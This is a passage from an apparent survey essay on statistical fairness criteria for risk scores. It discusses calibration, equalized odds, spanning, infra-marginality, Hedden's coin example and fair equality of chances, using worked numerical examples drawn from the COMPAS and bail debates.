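Under this rule, one group's average score can exceed another's only by as much as its base rate does. Higher scores for a group therefore still need a basis in actual outcomes. But the rule constrains only group averages. Suppose two groups each contain one person with the outcome and one without. In the first group, the person with the outcome scores 0.75 and the other person 0.67, while in the second group the scores are reversed. Base rate tracking holds because the groups have the same average score and the same base rate, even though the second group's scores rank its members in the wrong order.

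Nielsen and Stewart report a proof that base rate tracking, too, is compatible with balance only if base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. The same result follows from McNamara's short proof. The same limit applies to a version of base rate tracking that compares ratios instead of differences. For yes-or-no decisions, replacing calibration with sufficiency allows only one more case, in which the system is wrong about everyone.

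Nielsen and Stewart's own proposal, spanning, requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores in that group:

$$\min_{i\in a} R_i\ \le\ P(Y=1\mid A=a)\ \le\ \max_{i\in a} R_i.$$

If a quarter of a group reoffends but every member's score is above 0.25, the score violates spanning. It exaggerates the group's risk, and one can see this without looking at another group. Unlike base rate tracking, spanning is compatible with balance and even with full separation.

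Spanning is compatible with separation because it requires so little. Suppose that in both groups of the running example, 80 percent of people with the outcome and 20 percent of people without it score 0.8, and everyone else scores 0.2. The score satisfies separation, and it also satisfies spanning because both base rates lie between 0.2 and 0.8. But 80 percent of the people who score 0.8 in Group 1 have the outcome, compared with only 63 percent in Group 2, so the same score indicates a different chance of the outcome in each group. If the only scores are 0 and 1, a group satisfies spanning whenever at least one person in it scores 0 and at least one scores 1.

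Nielsen and Stewart accept that a developer could satisfy spanning trivially, but they propose it only as a necessary condition. They point out that a constant score also trivially satisfies equalized odds, and that a developer who scattered zeros and ones to satisfy spanning could not be sure of equal error rates without knowing the outcomes. This answers the worry about cheating but doesn't restore a score's common meaning across groups.

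They also argue that spanning preserves the ideal behind calibration. A score that satisfied spanning in every possible group, including groups of one person, would have to predict perfectly. The same is true of calibration, but not of sufficiency, which would allow a score of 0 for everyone with the outcome and 1 for everyone else. This argument matters little for an audit of a few large groups, where spanning allows large errors.

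### Outcomes that are not yes or no

Both tests extend to the many systems that predict an amount, such as income or medical cost. A calibrated score equals the average outcome among the people in each group who receive it. A balanced score has the same average in every group among people with the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an example in which an imperfect score passes both tests even though the groups have different average outcomes.

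In the example, the outcome $Y$ is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The system's only input is whether $Y$ is above one half, so its best score is 0.75 for people in the upper half and 0.25 for people in the lower half. Group membership depends only on which half a person is in. Group 1 contains 90 percent of the people in the upper half and 10 percent of those in the lower half, so the average outcome is 0.7 in Group 1 and 0.3 in Group 2.

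Among people who score 0.75, the average outcome is 0.75 in both groups, because outcomes within the upper half are distributed the same way in each group. The same reasoning applies to a score of 0.25, so the score is calibrated. It is also balanced, because a person's outcome determines their score. For example, everyone with an outcome of 0.6 scores 0.75, whatever their group. Yet the score is imperfect, since it gives the same prediction to people with outcomes of 0.51 and 0.99.

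The example satisfies both tests because the score perfectly identifies which half a person is in, and its remaining errors are unrelated to group. The conflict returns if a decision depends on a finer distinction. Suppose a lender cares only whether the outcome is above 0.75. The base rates are then 45 percent in Group 1 and 5 percent in Group 2. The best score is 0.5 for the upper half and 0 for the lower half, and is still calibrated in both groups. But among people whose outcome is not above 0.75, the average score is 0.41 in Group 1 and 0.03 in Group 2.

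Elzayn and Goldin also proved that the impossibility returns for amounts under two further conditions, provided that the score is calibrated overall. One is that Group 1's share of the people with outcome $y$ never falls as $y$ rises, or never rises. The other concerns $m(y)$, the average score of people with outcome $y$, which must not change faster than the outcome itself:

$$|m(y_2)-m(y_1)|\le|y_2-y_1|.$$

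If both conditions hold, a score can be calibrated and balanced only if group and outcome are unrelated or prediction is perfect. The example meets the first condition but not the second, because the average score jumps from 0.25 to 0.75 as the outcome passes one half. Noisy features usually smooth out such a jump, so few real scores are likely to be both calibrated and balanced in this way.

When outcomes are amounts rather than yes-or-no, greater accuracy also no longer guarantees a smaller total of miscalibration and imbalance. The total depends on whether the average error at each level of the outcome rises or falls with a group's share of the people at that level. In the example, the total is zero because, within each half, the errors average to zero and the groups' shares are constant.

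### When people respond to the rule

The theorems take base rates as given, but a decision rule can change how people behave. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, model people who choose whether to comply with a requirement, such as a tax law. Compliance is the positive outcome, and a positive decision is one that people want, such as no audit. Each person has a private cost of complying, $c$, which is negative for people who would rather comply anyway, and values a positive decision at $r$. The institution sees only a noisy signal of whether each person complied.

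Complying raises a person's chance of a favourable decision from the false positive rate to the true positive rate, so a person complies if

$$c\le r\,(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

A group's base rate is the share of its members whose costs are that low, so the institution can change the base rate by changing $r$, which Penn and Patty call the stakes.

In a model where the stakes of a decision affect whether people comply, an institution can always satisfy both equalized odds and predictive parity without reducing compliance in either group. It first randomizes some decisions so that the groups have equal error rates. It then sets the stakes for each group so that the same share of people comply. This gives the groups equal base rates, which is an exception in the original impossibility theorems.

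In one example, compliance costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, but the average cost is 0 in the first group and 1 in the second. Without incentives, 50 percent of the first group and 16 percent of the second comply. Suppose 80 percent of people who comply and 30 percent of those who don't receive a favourable decision. If that decision is worth 2 to members of the second group and nothing to members of the first, half of each group complies. Both tests are then satisfied, but the same decision has different consequences for the two groups.

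Whether the stakes have to differ between groups depends on how costs are distributed. If one group has a smaller share of people below every cost level, equal stakes leave that group less compliant. Equal stakes can produce equal compliance if the groups have the same share of people below some positive cost. In a second example, the groups have average costs of 0 and 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, and equal stakes can raise compliance to 84 percent in both. If the shares match only at a negative cost, equal stakes would have to penalize compliance to make it equal. In a third example, this reduces compliance from 50 and 84 percent to 16 percent in both groups.

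Penn and Patty present their construction as a proof of what is possible, not a policy recommendation. They note that fines scaled to income already attach different consequences to the same decision. Consequences that depended on race or sex would be much harder to defend.

Penn and Patty also assume that people understand the rule before they act, and that the distribution of costs in each group stays fixed. They exclude behaviour that can no longer change, such as past crimes, and characteristics such as a medical diagnosis. In their model, the behaviour comes before the decision, as in a tax audit. The result does not directly apply to bail and lending, where the decision comes before the predicted behaviour.

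## Reasons to judge fairness by calibration

When an institution cannot pass both tests, it has to decide which failure matters more. Five arguments favour keeping calibration and accepting unequal error rates, but only the argument about evidence directly supports calibration. The others are arguments for accurate risk estimates, or against the view that unequal error rates are unfair in themselves.

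### Scores as evidence

A risk score is evidence about a person, and calibration makes it equally strong evidence in every group. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, connects this to fairness. Suppose 70 percent of people who score 0.7 have the predicted outcome in one group, but only 50 percent do in another. An official who knows this has a reason to check a person's group before acting on the score, and so to treat two people with the same score differently. An official who doesn't know it will overestimate the risk of some people because of their group.

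Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, treats miscalibration between groups as a hidden difference in thresholds. If the same score corresponds to a risk of 80 percent among men and 60 percent among women, officials who flag everyone with that score hold women to a stricter standard, even though the rule looks the same for both.

COMPAS scores were miscalibrated by gender in Broward County, where women reoffended about as often as men who scored two points lower. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention anecdotal reports that some judges mentally discount women's scores for this reason. Recalibrating the score would make the same correction openly and by the same amount in every courtroom.

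Strictly, the argument supports only sufficiency, since a score can be equally strong evidence in every group without matching the outcome rate. Hedden accepts that fairness may require only sufficiency, and that calibration adds a separate requirement of accuracy. But a score can satisfy sufficiency even if it ranks people backwards. Corbett-Davies and Goel give the example of a score equal to one minus the true risk. A court that treated this score as the true risk would detain the safest defendants.

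The legal scholar Deborah Hellman objects that calibration concerns beliefs, whereas fairness concerns actions. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, a survey by one of the researchers who proved the theorem for scores, presents this as a reason to look at error rates instead. Long's example partly answers the objection, because a miscalibrated belief leads to unequal treatment once officials apply a threshold to it. The philosopher Lily Hu doubts that equal rates in two groups settle what a score means for one person, since everyone belongs to many groups.

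### One threshold for everybody

Decision theory supplies an argument about what officials should do once they have an accurate estimate of risk. Suppose a person's true risk is $r$. If officials flag this person, there is a chance $r$ of a true positive, with benefit $b_{TP}$, and a chance $1-r$ of a false positive, with cost $c_{FP}$. If they do not, there is a chance $1-r$ of a true negative, with benefit $b_{TN}$, and a chance $r$ of a false negative, with cost $c_{FN}$. Flagging is at least as good on average if

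$$r\,b_{TP}-(1-r)\,c_{FP}\;\ge\;(1-r)\,b_{TN}-r\,c_{FN}.$$

Collecting the terms in $r$ gives

$$r\;\ge\;\frac{b_{TN}+c_{FP}}{b_{TP}+b_{TN}+c_{FP}+c_{FN}}.$$

The right side contains only costs and benefits, so it is a threshold on risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel apply the rule to bail. Detention has a cost, $c_{\text{det}}$, whether or not the defendant would have committed a crime. If the defendant would have, detention also brings a benefit, $b_{\text{crime}}$, from preventing it. A true positive is therefore worth $b_{\text{crime}}-c_{\text{det}}$, a false positive costs $c_{\text{det}}$, and releasing someone counts as zero either way. The rule becomes

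$$r\;\ge\;\frac{c_{\text{det}}}{b_{\text{crime}}}.$$

If preventing a crime does twice as much good as a detention does harm, a court should detain defendants whose risk is at least 50 percent. If it does four times as much good, the threshold falls to 25 percent.

Group membership can help to estimate $r$, but it does not appear in the formula, so two people with the same risk should receive the same decision. Suppose the right threshold is 0.5, but officials detain members of one group only if their risk is above 0.7. They would then release someone from that group with a risk of 0.65 while detaining someone from another group with a risk of 0.55. Detaining the first person instead of the second would prevent more crime without increasing the number of people detained.

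Corbett-Davies and Goel link this waste to what the economist Gary Becker called taste-based discrimination, in which people give up some benefit to avoid dealing with a group. They also link it to the American law of disparate impact, which forbids some practices that fall more heavily on one group and lack a justification. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma for promotion, which excluded many Black employees and had little to do with how well people did the job. A single threshold on accurate risk estimates may also affect groups unequally, but unlike the diploma requirement it has a justification, since any other rule would detain more people for the same reduction in crime.

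This argument supports using accurate risk estimates and a single threshold, rather than calibration itself, although defenders of calibration often cite it. Such estimates are usually calibrated, but Corbett-Davies and Goel call that "largely incidental" to the appeal of the approach. Calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy, and a lender can satisfy it while redlining (refusing loans according to neighbourhood).

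Calibration also does not guarantee a single threshold when a tool reports only labels such as "low" and "high". Suppose that, in the first of two groups, "high" covers equal numbers of people with risks of 0.6 and 0.8, and everyone labelled "low" has a risk of 0.3. In the second group, everyone labelled "high" has a risk of 0.7, while 40 percent of those labelled "low" have a risk of 0.6 and the rest have a risk of 0.1. In both groups, 70 percent of people labelled "high" and 30 percent of people labelled "low" have the outcome. The labels are perfectly calibrated, but a court that detained everyone labelled "high" would detain people with a risk of 0.6 in the first group and release people with the same risk in the second. An auditor therefore needs the cutoffs on the underlying score as well as the outcome rate for each label.

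The single threshold also depends on the assumption that harms and benefits are the same for everyone. Corbett-Davies and Goel, drawing on the legal scholar Aziz Huq, acknowledge that detaining Black defendants might do more social harm than detaining white defendants. If preventing a crime does 4 units of good, and a detention does 1 unit of harm in one group and 1.5 in another, the same formula gives thresholds of 0.25 and 0.375. Different standards may also be reasonable when decisions affect third parties, as when a university admits a diverse class to benefit all its students. The formula shows that equal thresholds follow from equal stakes, but people can disagree about whether the stakes are equal.

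A related worry is that the formula maximizes a total regardless of who gains and who loses. Corbett-Davies and Goel partly answer this for bail. Most victims of violent crime know the offender, so much of the harm from a wrong release falls on the defendant's own community, as does much of the harm from detention. If the harms and benefits stay within each community, the threshold that is best overall is also best for each one.

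### Errors far from the threshold

Groups held to the same threshold can still have very different error rates. The threshold determines what happens to people just above or below it, but a group's error rate also depends on how many of its members have risks far from the threshold. Economists call this problem infra-marginality. Ian Ayres discussed it in 2002 in connection with racial disparities in policing.

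In the running example, suppose the scores equal people's true risks and officials flag everyone who scores 0.5 or higher. A third group, of 600 people, has the same base rate as Group 1, but its members' risks are closer together.

| | True risks | Base rate | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 300 people at 0.8, 300 at 0.2 | 0.5 | 20% | 20% |
| Group 2 | 100 people at 0.8, 500 at 0.2 | 0.3 | 4.8% | 56% |
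| Group 3 | 300 people at 0.6, 300 at 0.4 | 0.5 | 40% | 40% |

Groups 1 and 2 have different average risks, and Groups 1 and 3 have the same average but different spreads. Either difference is enough to change both error rates, even though officials apply one standard to all 1,800 people. A high false positive rate could mean that officials use a lower threshold for a group, that more of the group's members are high-risk, or that their risks are harder to tell apart.

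A group's false positive rate can also fall for reasons that are not improvements. Corbett-Davies and Goel imagine prosecutors who start enforcing minor drug laws in a way that mostly affects Black people. The people newly arrested pose little risk of violence, so courts release them before trial. The false positive rate for Black defendants then falls, because the number of people wrongly detained stays the same while the number of people without the outcome grows. In the running example, needlessly arresting 1,000 more people from Group 1, each with a 4 percent risk, would add 960 people without the outcome. The group's false positive rate would fall from 60 in 300 to 60 in 1,260, or 4.8 percent, which is exactly the rate in Group 2, so the gap would disappear.

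Worse predictions can have a similar effect. Using the Broward County data, Corbett-Davies and Goel estimated each defendant's risk of a new arrest for a violent offence. The estimates ranked Black defendants about as well as white defendants, with AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.75, but a shared threshold of 25 percent produced a much higher false positive rate for Black defendants. The researchers then discarded information by grouping low-risk and high-risk Black defendants together and giving them all the group's average risk, which left fewer of them above the threshold. By the time the false positive rates were equal, the AUROC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, little better than chance. A court using these estimates would no longer detain the riskiest Black defendants, because which ones it detained would depend largely on luck.

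A court could equalize the rates with less damage by using different thresholds. If 25 percent is the right threshold for everyone, the least harmful way to equalize false positive rates in these data is to detain white defendants above 17 percent and Black defendants above 31 percent. (The paper reverses these figures in one sentence, but the effects it describes fit only this order.) The court would then detain some white defendants whose risk is too low to justify detention and release some Black defendants whose risk is high enough to justify it. If the released defendants' victims mostly lived nearby, Black communities would suffer the extra crime.

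Infra-marginality is also a problem for predictive parity. The positive predictive value is the average risk of everyone above the threshold, so it depends partly on people far above the threshold. In the table, 80 percent of flagged people in Group 1 have the outcome, compared with 60 percent in Group 3. Northpointe defended COMPAS mainly by arguing that flagged people were rearrested at similar rates whatever their race. That is no better evidence that COMPAS applied a single standard than ProPublica's comparison of error rates was evidence that it didn't.

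The argument also takes the distribution of risk as given, but the spread of that distribution depends on which features the developer collected. With better data, the 300 people in Group 3 who appear to have a risk of 0.6 might prove to be a mixture of much safer and much more dangerous people. Corbett-Davies and Goel reply that the available data usually leave a developer little choice. When the developer does have a choice, they could have reduced an error gap caused by uninformative data, and using a shared threshold does not excuse that gap.

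### A complaint about false positives

Long argues that unequal false positive rates are not unfair in themselves. A Black defendant whom a court detained based on a COMPAS score, but who did not go on to reoffend, might complain of having faced a greater risk of this mistake than a white defendant who also did not reoffend. According to Long, this complaint confuses a group's false positive rate with a person's risk of error. If the defendant had been white, with the same record and questionnaire answers, COMPAS would have produced the same score, because race is not an input.

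In the running example, the system flags a person in Group 1 who scores 0.8 but does not have the outcome. If that person had belonged to Group 2 with the same features, they would still have scored 0.8 and been flagged. Group 2 has a lower false positive rate because so many of its other members score 0.2, which would not help this person.

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, sets out Long's argument in three premises:

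1. A higher false positive rate does not give members of a group a reason to wish that they had belonged to a group with a lower one.
2. If an inequality gives nobody such a reason, nobody can complain that it makes the procedure unfair to them.
3. If nobody can complain of this, the inequality is not enough to make the procedure unfair.

The most obvious objection is to the comparison behind the first premise. Race affects schooling, work and contact with the police, so a Black defendant who had grown up white would probably have had a different record and a lower score. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks Long can plausibly answer that the argument concerns only procedural fairness, meaning whether a procedure treats people with the same record alike. Whether the record itself reflects injustice is a question about society more broadly. This answer protects the argument but narrows it, because a score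 can meet Long's test and still pass on the effects of an unjust society to the people it assesses.

### Coins and rooms

Hedden also concludes that unequal error rates need not be unfair, but does so using a hypothetical case in which prediction is plainly fair. Each person receives a coin at random, labeled with its chance of landing heads, and then enters one of two rooms at random. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads, which is the positive outcome. The algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5.

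This doesn't seem to treat anyone unfairly because of their room. The algorithm doesn't use the room, the label is the right thing to look at, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose that Room A contains 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125, while Room B contains 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land exactly as often as their labels predict, ten people in each room get heads. Nine of the ten in Room A have coins labelled 0.75, and six of the ten in Room B have coins labelled 0.6.

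| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| Negative predictive value | 87.5% | 60% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| Share for whom the algorithm predicts heads | 60% | 50% |
| Share of predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

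The algorithm satisfies only one of the eleven statistical criteria that Hedden considers, calibration within groups. It fails equalized odds, balance, predictive parity and demographic parity. These failures arise because the coins in Room A mostly have chances of heads far from 0.5, while those in Room B have chances close to it. The impossibility theorems do not explain the failures, because the base rates are equal.

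If the algorithm is fair even though its false positive rates differ between groups, then fairness does not require equal false positive rates. Hedden also argues that, because the algorithm is perfectly fair, the differences do not make it even slightly unfair. The same conclusion applies to predictive parity as well as equalized odds, so it does not support defending a system on the grounds that its predictive values are equal.

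The example is consistent with calibration being necessary for fairness, but doesn't prove that it is. Hedden's positive reason for requiring calibration is the argument about evidence. The example also doesn't show that calibration is sufficient, and Hedden thinks it probably isn't, because fairness may also restrict how an algorithm reaches its predictions, for example by forbidding the use of group membership. That restriction can conflict with calibration. Suppose the coins had no labels, but everyone knew that each coin in Room A had a 0.1 chance of heads and each coin in Room B a 0.3 chance. The predictions could then be calibrated only by using the room, and Hedden would give up the ban on using group membership.

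Unequal error rates can still be evidence of unfairness. In a real system, they may be a sign that the algorithm relies on a proxy for race. The strength of this evidence depends on how risk is distributed in each group.

Hedden argues that the predictions about coins would not be unfair to anyone on account of their room even if prizes and penalties depended on them. Hedden also distinguishes a fair prediction from a fair use of it. A city that charges drivers to enter the centre at rush hour could ease the burden on poorer drivers by cutting their taxes instead of abandoning the charge. Similarly, a court could keep an accurate score and change what happens to people with high scores. *On the advantages of distinguishing between predictive and allocative fairness* makes a similar division, treating systematic errors about a group as a problem with the prediction and unjust distributions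 of goods as a problem with the decision.

Lazar and Stone (2023), in *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, argue that a model that performs worse for a systematically disadvantaged group can be open to moral criticism whatever its later effects. Hedden's coin example does not refute this view, because the people in Room B have no history of disadvantage. The example counts against a rule that error rates must be equal between any two groups, but refuting a rule that protects only historically disadvantaged groups would require a different counterexample.

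### Whether people are like coins

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that Hedden's argument is valid but doubt that it applies to most real systems. Hertweck (2023), in a summary of the paper, explains that one can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that same coin a thousand times, but no court can observe a defendant's next two years more than once, so a model has to estimate the risk from what other people did. Since the coin example involves only predictions from a person's own data, equal error rates might still be necessary for fairness when predictions rely on other people's data.

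Hedden gives a second version of the example that partly answers this objection. An algorithm predicts something like reoffending from real people's features, and the people are then randomly assigned to two rooms. The error rates may differ between the rooms, depending on who ends up in each, but the algorithm is still not unfair to anyone because of their room. Such an algorithm could learn from other people's data, but Hedden also assumes that each person's score equals their own probability of the outcome. Data from other people can establish only how often people with the same recorded features have the outcome, so the objection still partly applies.

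A critic might go further and say that it is always wrong to judge individuals by what similar people did, so no statistical test could make such predictions fair. Viganò and colleagues reply that other duties, such as preventing serious harm, can override the principle of treating people as individuals. Even then, the predictions have to be fair, and in their view fairness criteria can help ensure this.

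### Who bears the cost of a misleading score

Fairness may require calibration only for some uses. Loi and Heitz (2022) reach this conclusion in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* by comparing a film recommender with a judge. They define unfairness as wrongful discrimination, following Lippert-Rasmussen's account. On this account, discrimination involves treating people worse because they belong to a socially important group, through acts of a kind that leave the group worse off or express hostility or contempt.

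In the film example, Ann and Bob each receive a score that they take to be their chance of enjoying a film. A film they like is worth 1, a film they dislike is worth −1, and not watching is worth 0. With a chance $p$ of enjoyment, watching is worth $2p-1$ on average, so they should watch whenever $p$ is above 0.5. The scores are calibrated for women but not for men. If both receive a score of 0.6, but Ann's actual chance is 60 percent and Bob's is 40 percent, they both watch, and Ann gains 0.2 on average while Bob loses 0.2. Men are worse off because the system gives them misleading scores, so Loi and Heitz regard it as discriminating against them.

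Equal error rates would not solve the problem. Suppose men and women are equally likely to watch a film they should have skipped, but the men had a 10 percent chance of enjoying those films and the women had a 40 percent chance. A man then loses 0.8 on average from each mistake, and a woman loses 0.2.

The judge's decisions affect other people. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each prisoner who is denied parole but would not have reoffended, and no harm in any other case. The judge starts with calibrated scores and sets different thresholds for men and women so that the error rates are equal. The labels "high risk" and "low risk" then correspond to different reoffending rates for men and women. But among prisoners who would not reoffend, men and women suffer the same average harm, so neither sex is worse off and there is no discrimination as defined.

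This result depends on whom the average includes. Suppose 50 percent of men and 30 percent of women would reoffend, and the false positive rate is 20 percent for both. For every 100 prisoners of each sex, the judge would wrongly keep 10 men and 14 women in prison. Loi and Heitz recognize that averaging over all prisoners would require a condition other than equal error rates, but they point out that this condition doesn't require calibration either.

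A defender of calibration could reply that only the labels fail the test, since the judge's original scores are calibrated. Loi and Heitz answer that the label determines who stays in prison. They add that the judge could have reached equal error rates by applying one threshold to miscalibrated scores. The two sides disagree about whether fairness concerns individuals near the threshold or the average effect on a group. Under the judge's rule, a man and a woman with the same risk may receive different decisions, which Corbett-Davies and Goel would consider unfair to one of them. Loi and Heitz do not count this difference as discrimination if the harms are equal overall.

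### The comparison with hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen objects that people do not demand calibration in more familiar settings. Imagine that 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Because past discrimination kept women from gaining experience, 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women are. A hiring committee judges each applicant correctly 90 percent of the time, whether the applicant is a man or a woman. It would also reach the same verdict on the same application if the name changed from John to Joan.

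| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified, and the committee agrees | 162 | 18 |
| Unqualified, but the committee thinks otherwise | 32 | 48 |
| Share of approved applicants who are qualified | 84% | 27% |
| Share of unqualified applicants whom the committee approves | 10% | 10% |
| Share of qualified applicants whom the committee rejects | 10% | 10% |

The committee satisfies equalized odds, but its approval is much stronger evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. Researchers who used the standard test for hiring bias, sending matched applications under male and female names, would still find none, and most people would presumably agree with them. If the committee then tried to correct the imbalance by giving every man five extra points, approved men might still be more likely to be qualified than approved women. Anyone who thinks fairness requires calibration would have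 to say that men could still complain of bias against them, which Lippert-Rasmussen finds hard to believe.

If miscalibration is not unfair in hiring, a defender of calibration has to explain why it is unfair in sentencing. Lippert-Rasmussen considers several possible differences and rejects them. The use of an algorithm cannot matter by itself, since a computer that approved the same applicants as the committee would be no less fair. The difference between a harm like prison and a benefit like a job also doesn't seem to matter, because the judgment about hiring would stay the same if the job turned out to be a bad one. State involvement doesn't seem to explain the difference either, since public employers hire people too. Lippert-Rasmussen admits that a better explanation may exist.

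Lippert-Rasmussen also turns Long's argument against calibration. An unqualified man has a 10 percent chance of getting the committee's approval, and so does an unqualified woman. The man therefore has no reason to wish he had been a woman, even though the same verdict implies a different probability of being qualified for each sex. If the lack of such a reason shows that unequal false positive rates are not unfair, it should show the same about miscalibration. Lippert-Rasmussen suggests that miscalibration is unfair only when it does not result from different base rates. He does not conclude that courts should adjust their scores to equalize error rates, since they must also consider crime prevention and political legitimacy.

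Long's argument can survive this reversal only if the comparison holds a person's risk fixed instead of their record. A woman who scores 7 on COMPAS would also have scored 7 as a man with the same record, so by that comparison she has no complaint about a score that overstates her risk. She does have a complaint if her risk is held fixed, because a man with that risk would score about 5. By the same standard, men in the hiring example have a complaint too. Because more of the men are qualified, a man with the same chance of being qualified as a woman has a weaker application, so the committee is less likely to approve him.

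The hiring example is therefore a problem for anyone who would use group membership to make predictions more accurate. To calibrate its judgments without better evidence, the committee would have to count being male as a qualification. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept taking sex into account in women's risk scores, where it leads to fewer detentions, but in hiring it would add to the disadvantage caused by past discrimination. More informative applications would reduce the conflict. If the committee judged 99 percent of applicants of each sex correctly, 98 percent of the men it approved and 80 percent of the women would be qualified, and it would gain much less by considering an applicant's sex.

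## Reasons to judge fairness by equal error rates

Most people would probably call the hiring committee in Lippert-Rasmussen's example fair, and a natural explanation is that a qualified woman has the same chance of approval as a qualified man. Defenders of equalized odds apply the same reasoning to burdens such as detention. They argue that people who would not reoffend are alike in the respect that matters to a bail court, so their risk of mistaken detention should not depend on their group. In the running example, if a flag means jail, that risk is 1 in 5 for Group 1 and 1 in 21 for Group 2.

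### Equal prospects for people with equal claims

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2023) argue in *Fair equality of chances for prediction-based decisions* that if courts convicted 30 percent of innocent Black men and 20 percent of innocent white men, the gap would be unfair unless something else outweighed it. In their view, race would not have to cause the gap, as long as race and wrongful conviction were reliably correlated. Long would disagree, because an innocent Black defendant might have received the same verdict on the same evidence if he had been white.

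A different objection is that equal rates for groups do not give individuals equal chances. The philosopher Sune Holm defended equal error rates using John Broome's principle that fairness requires satisfying people's claims in proportion to their strength. If there are too few kidneys for patients with equal claims, a lottery at least gives each patient the same chance. Castro and Loi, in *The Fair Chances in Algorithmic Fairness*, reply that many algorithms, unlike a lottery, always give the same answer for the same inputs, so each person's chance of a false positive is in effect either 0 or 1, whatever the group's rate.

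Equal error rates across groups can also hide unequal rates in smaller groups within them. Suppose a court wrongly detains 30 of 100 harmless Black women, 30 of 100 harmless white men, 10 of 100 harmless Black men and 10 of 100 harmless white women. The rate is 20 percent for each race and each sex, but harmless Black women are three times as likely to be detained as harmless white women. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) also argue in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* that equalizing error rates between groups can conflict with treating similar individuals alike, if the adjustment makes the chance of being flagged jump between nearby scores.

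Loi and colleagues avoid the objection with a weaker principle, fair equality of chances. It allows some luck, but luck is unfair when it favours one socially important group over another. A court might happen to acquit innocent people born on odd dates more often than those born on even dates. This is unjust to the innocent people it convicts, but it need not be unfair, because birth dates do not define socially important groups.

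To state this exactly, let $U$ be the benefit or harm that a person receives and $J$ whatever justifies giving people different amounts of it. The principle requires that, for every value $j$,

$$E[U\mid J=j,\,A=a]\ \text{ is the same for every group } a.$$

A separate theory of justice has to supply $U$ and $J$, and the choice determines which statistical test follows.

Suppose a city gives out cash to keep children in school, and justice requires paying every child who would otherwise leave early and nobody else. The benefit is then the decision, so $U=D$, and the justification is the outcome, so $J=Y$. The formula becomes separation: children who would leave early must have the same chance of cash in every racial group, and so must children who would stay. (An auditor would need the outcome without the cash, since a payment may keep a child in school.)

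If 50 percent of children in one group and 30 percent in another would leave early, and both error rates are 20 percent in each group, then 80 percent of recipients in the first group need the money, compared with 63 percent in the second. Among children whom the city turns down, 20 percent in the first group and 10 percent in the second would leave. By this measure, the city is stricter with the group in greater need, which Loi and colleagues admit is awkward. They accept the result because violating either criterion seems wrong in some way, and their principle at least gives a reason for choosing between them.

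Their case for sufficiency involves a company that lets amateurs drive a Formula 1 car. After ten hours of practice, it advises each driver either to race or to stay out. Suppose survival is the only benefit at stake, and drivers who ignore a warning have a weaker claim to safety than drivers the company cleared. The outcome is then the benefit and the advice is the justification, so $U=Y$ and $J=D$. Drivers given the same advice must be equally likely to survive, whatever their group.

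This second case depends on an unusual moral theory, as Loi and colleagues acknowledge, and it leaves out the pleasure of driving. Fleisher's *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence* describes a more familiar case in which calibration seems to matter more. In it, consumers use a credit score to judge whether they can repay a loan. If both the decision and its outcome affect people's interests, the principle may support neither test.

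Fleisher doubts that the principle makes separation necessary even in the school example. If the city also wanted to redress past injustice, it might give extra cash to Black children, which would make the error rates unequal without seeming unfair. Loi and colleagues could answer that this city has a different view of who should receive the money, so $J$ is no longer just the risk of leaving school. Fleisher anticipates this reply and calls it ad hoc, but a city that counts past injustice as a reason for payment has changed what justifies a payment. Fleisher also suggests paying every child, but that would satisfy separation, because every group would have a false positive rate of 100 percent and a false negative rate of zero.

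### Outcomes that nobody knows yet

People would object if juries convicted innocent members of one race more often than those of another, even though juries don't know who is innocent. Similarly, a judge's decisions can be assessed by who later reoffends, though this may seem strange because the judge can't know that when deciding. Loi and colleagues accept that an auditor can check their principle only afterwards.

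The comparison with trials is imperfect, because a defendant is already guilty or innocent when a trial begins, but whether a defendant will reoffend may not be settled at a bail hearing. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, concedes that it is less clear what counts as an error when a score gives the likelihood of a future event. If a court releases ten people who each have a 30 percent risk, and three of them reoffend, it is hard to say that the court made three mistakes and seven correct decisions, because all ten were equally risky when it released them.

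Both sides could accept the formula for fair equality of chances and still disagree about what entitles a court to detain someone, which the formula represents as $J$. If only a person's actual conduct can justify detention, $J$ is the outcome and equalized odds follows. If risk can justify detention, $J$ is the person's true risk, and the formula requires people with equal risk to have an equal chance of detention. A shared threshold on accurate risk estimates satisfies that requirement, even when the error rates differ.

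Someone who accepts risk as the justification can still defend a revised form of equal error rates, in which "low-risk" describes the person and not the file. Living in a poor neighbourhood with few jobs may make people's files look dangerous, even if they are no more inclined to offend than anyone else. Courts may then mistake low-risk people for high-risk people more often in that neighbourhood, which seems unfair to them. Hedden's coins are not a counterexample to the revised criterion, because each coin is labelled with its real chance of heads and the algorithm puts every coin on the correct side of 0.5. But an auditor can't calculate the revised error rates, because no record shows a defendant's real disposition.

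Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, make a more technical objection. They draw diagrams with arrows from each variable to those that depend on it. In their loan example, race affects credit ratings and credit ratings affect repayment. The interest rate also affects repayment but has no connection with race. A prediction that uses only the interest rate will usually fail separation, even though it might seem harmless.

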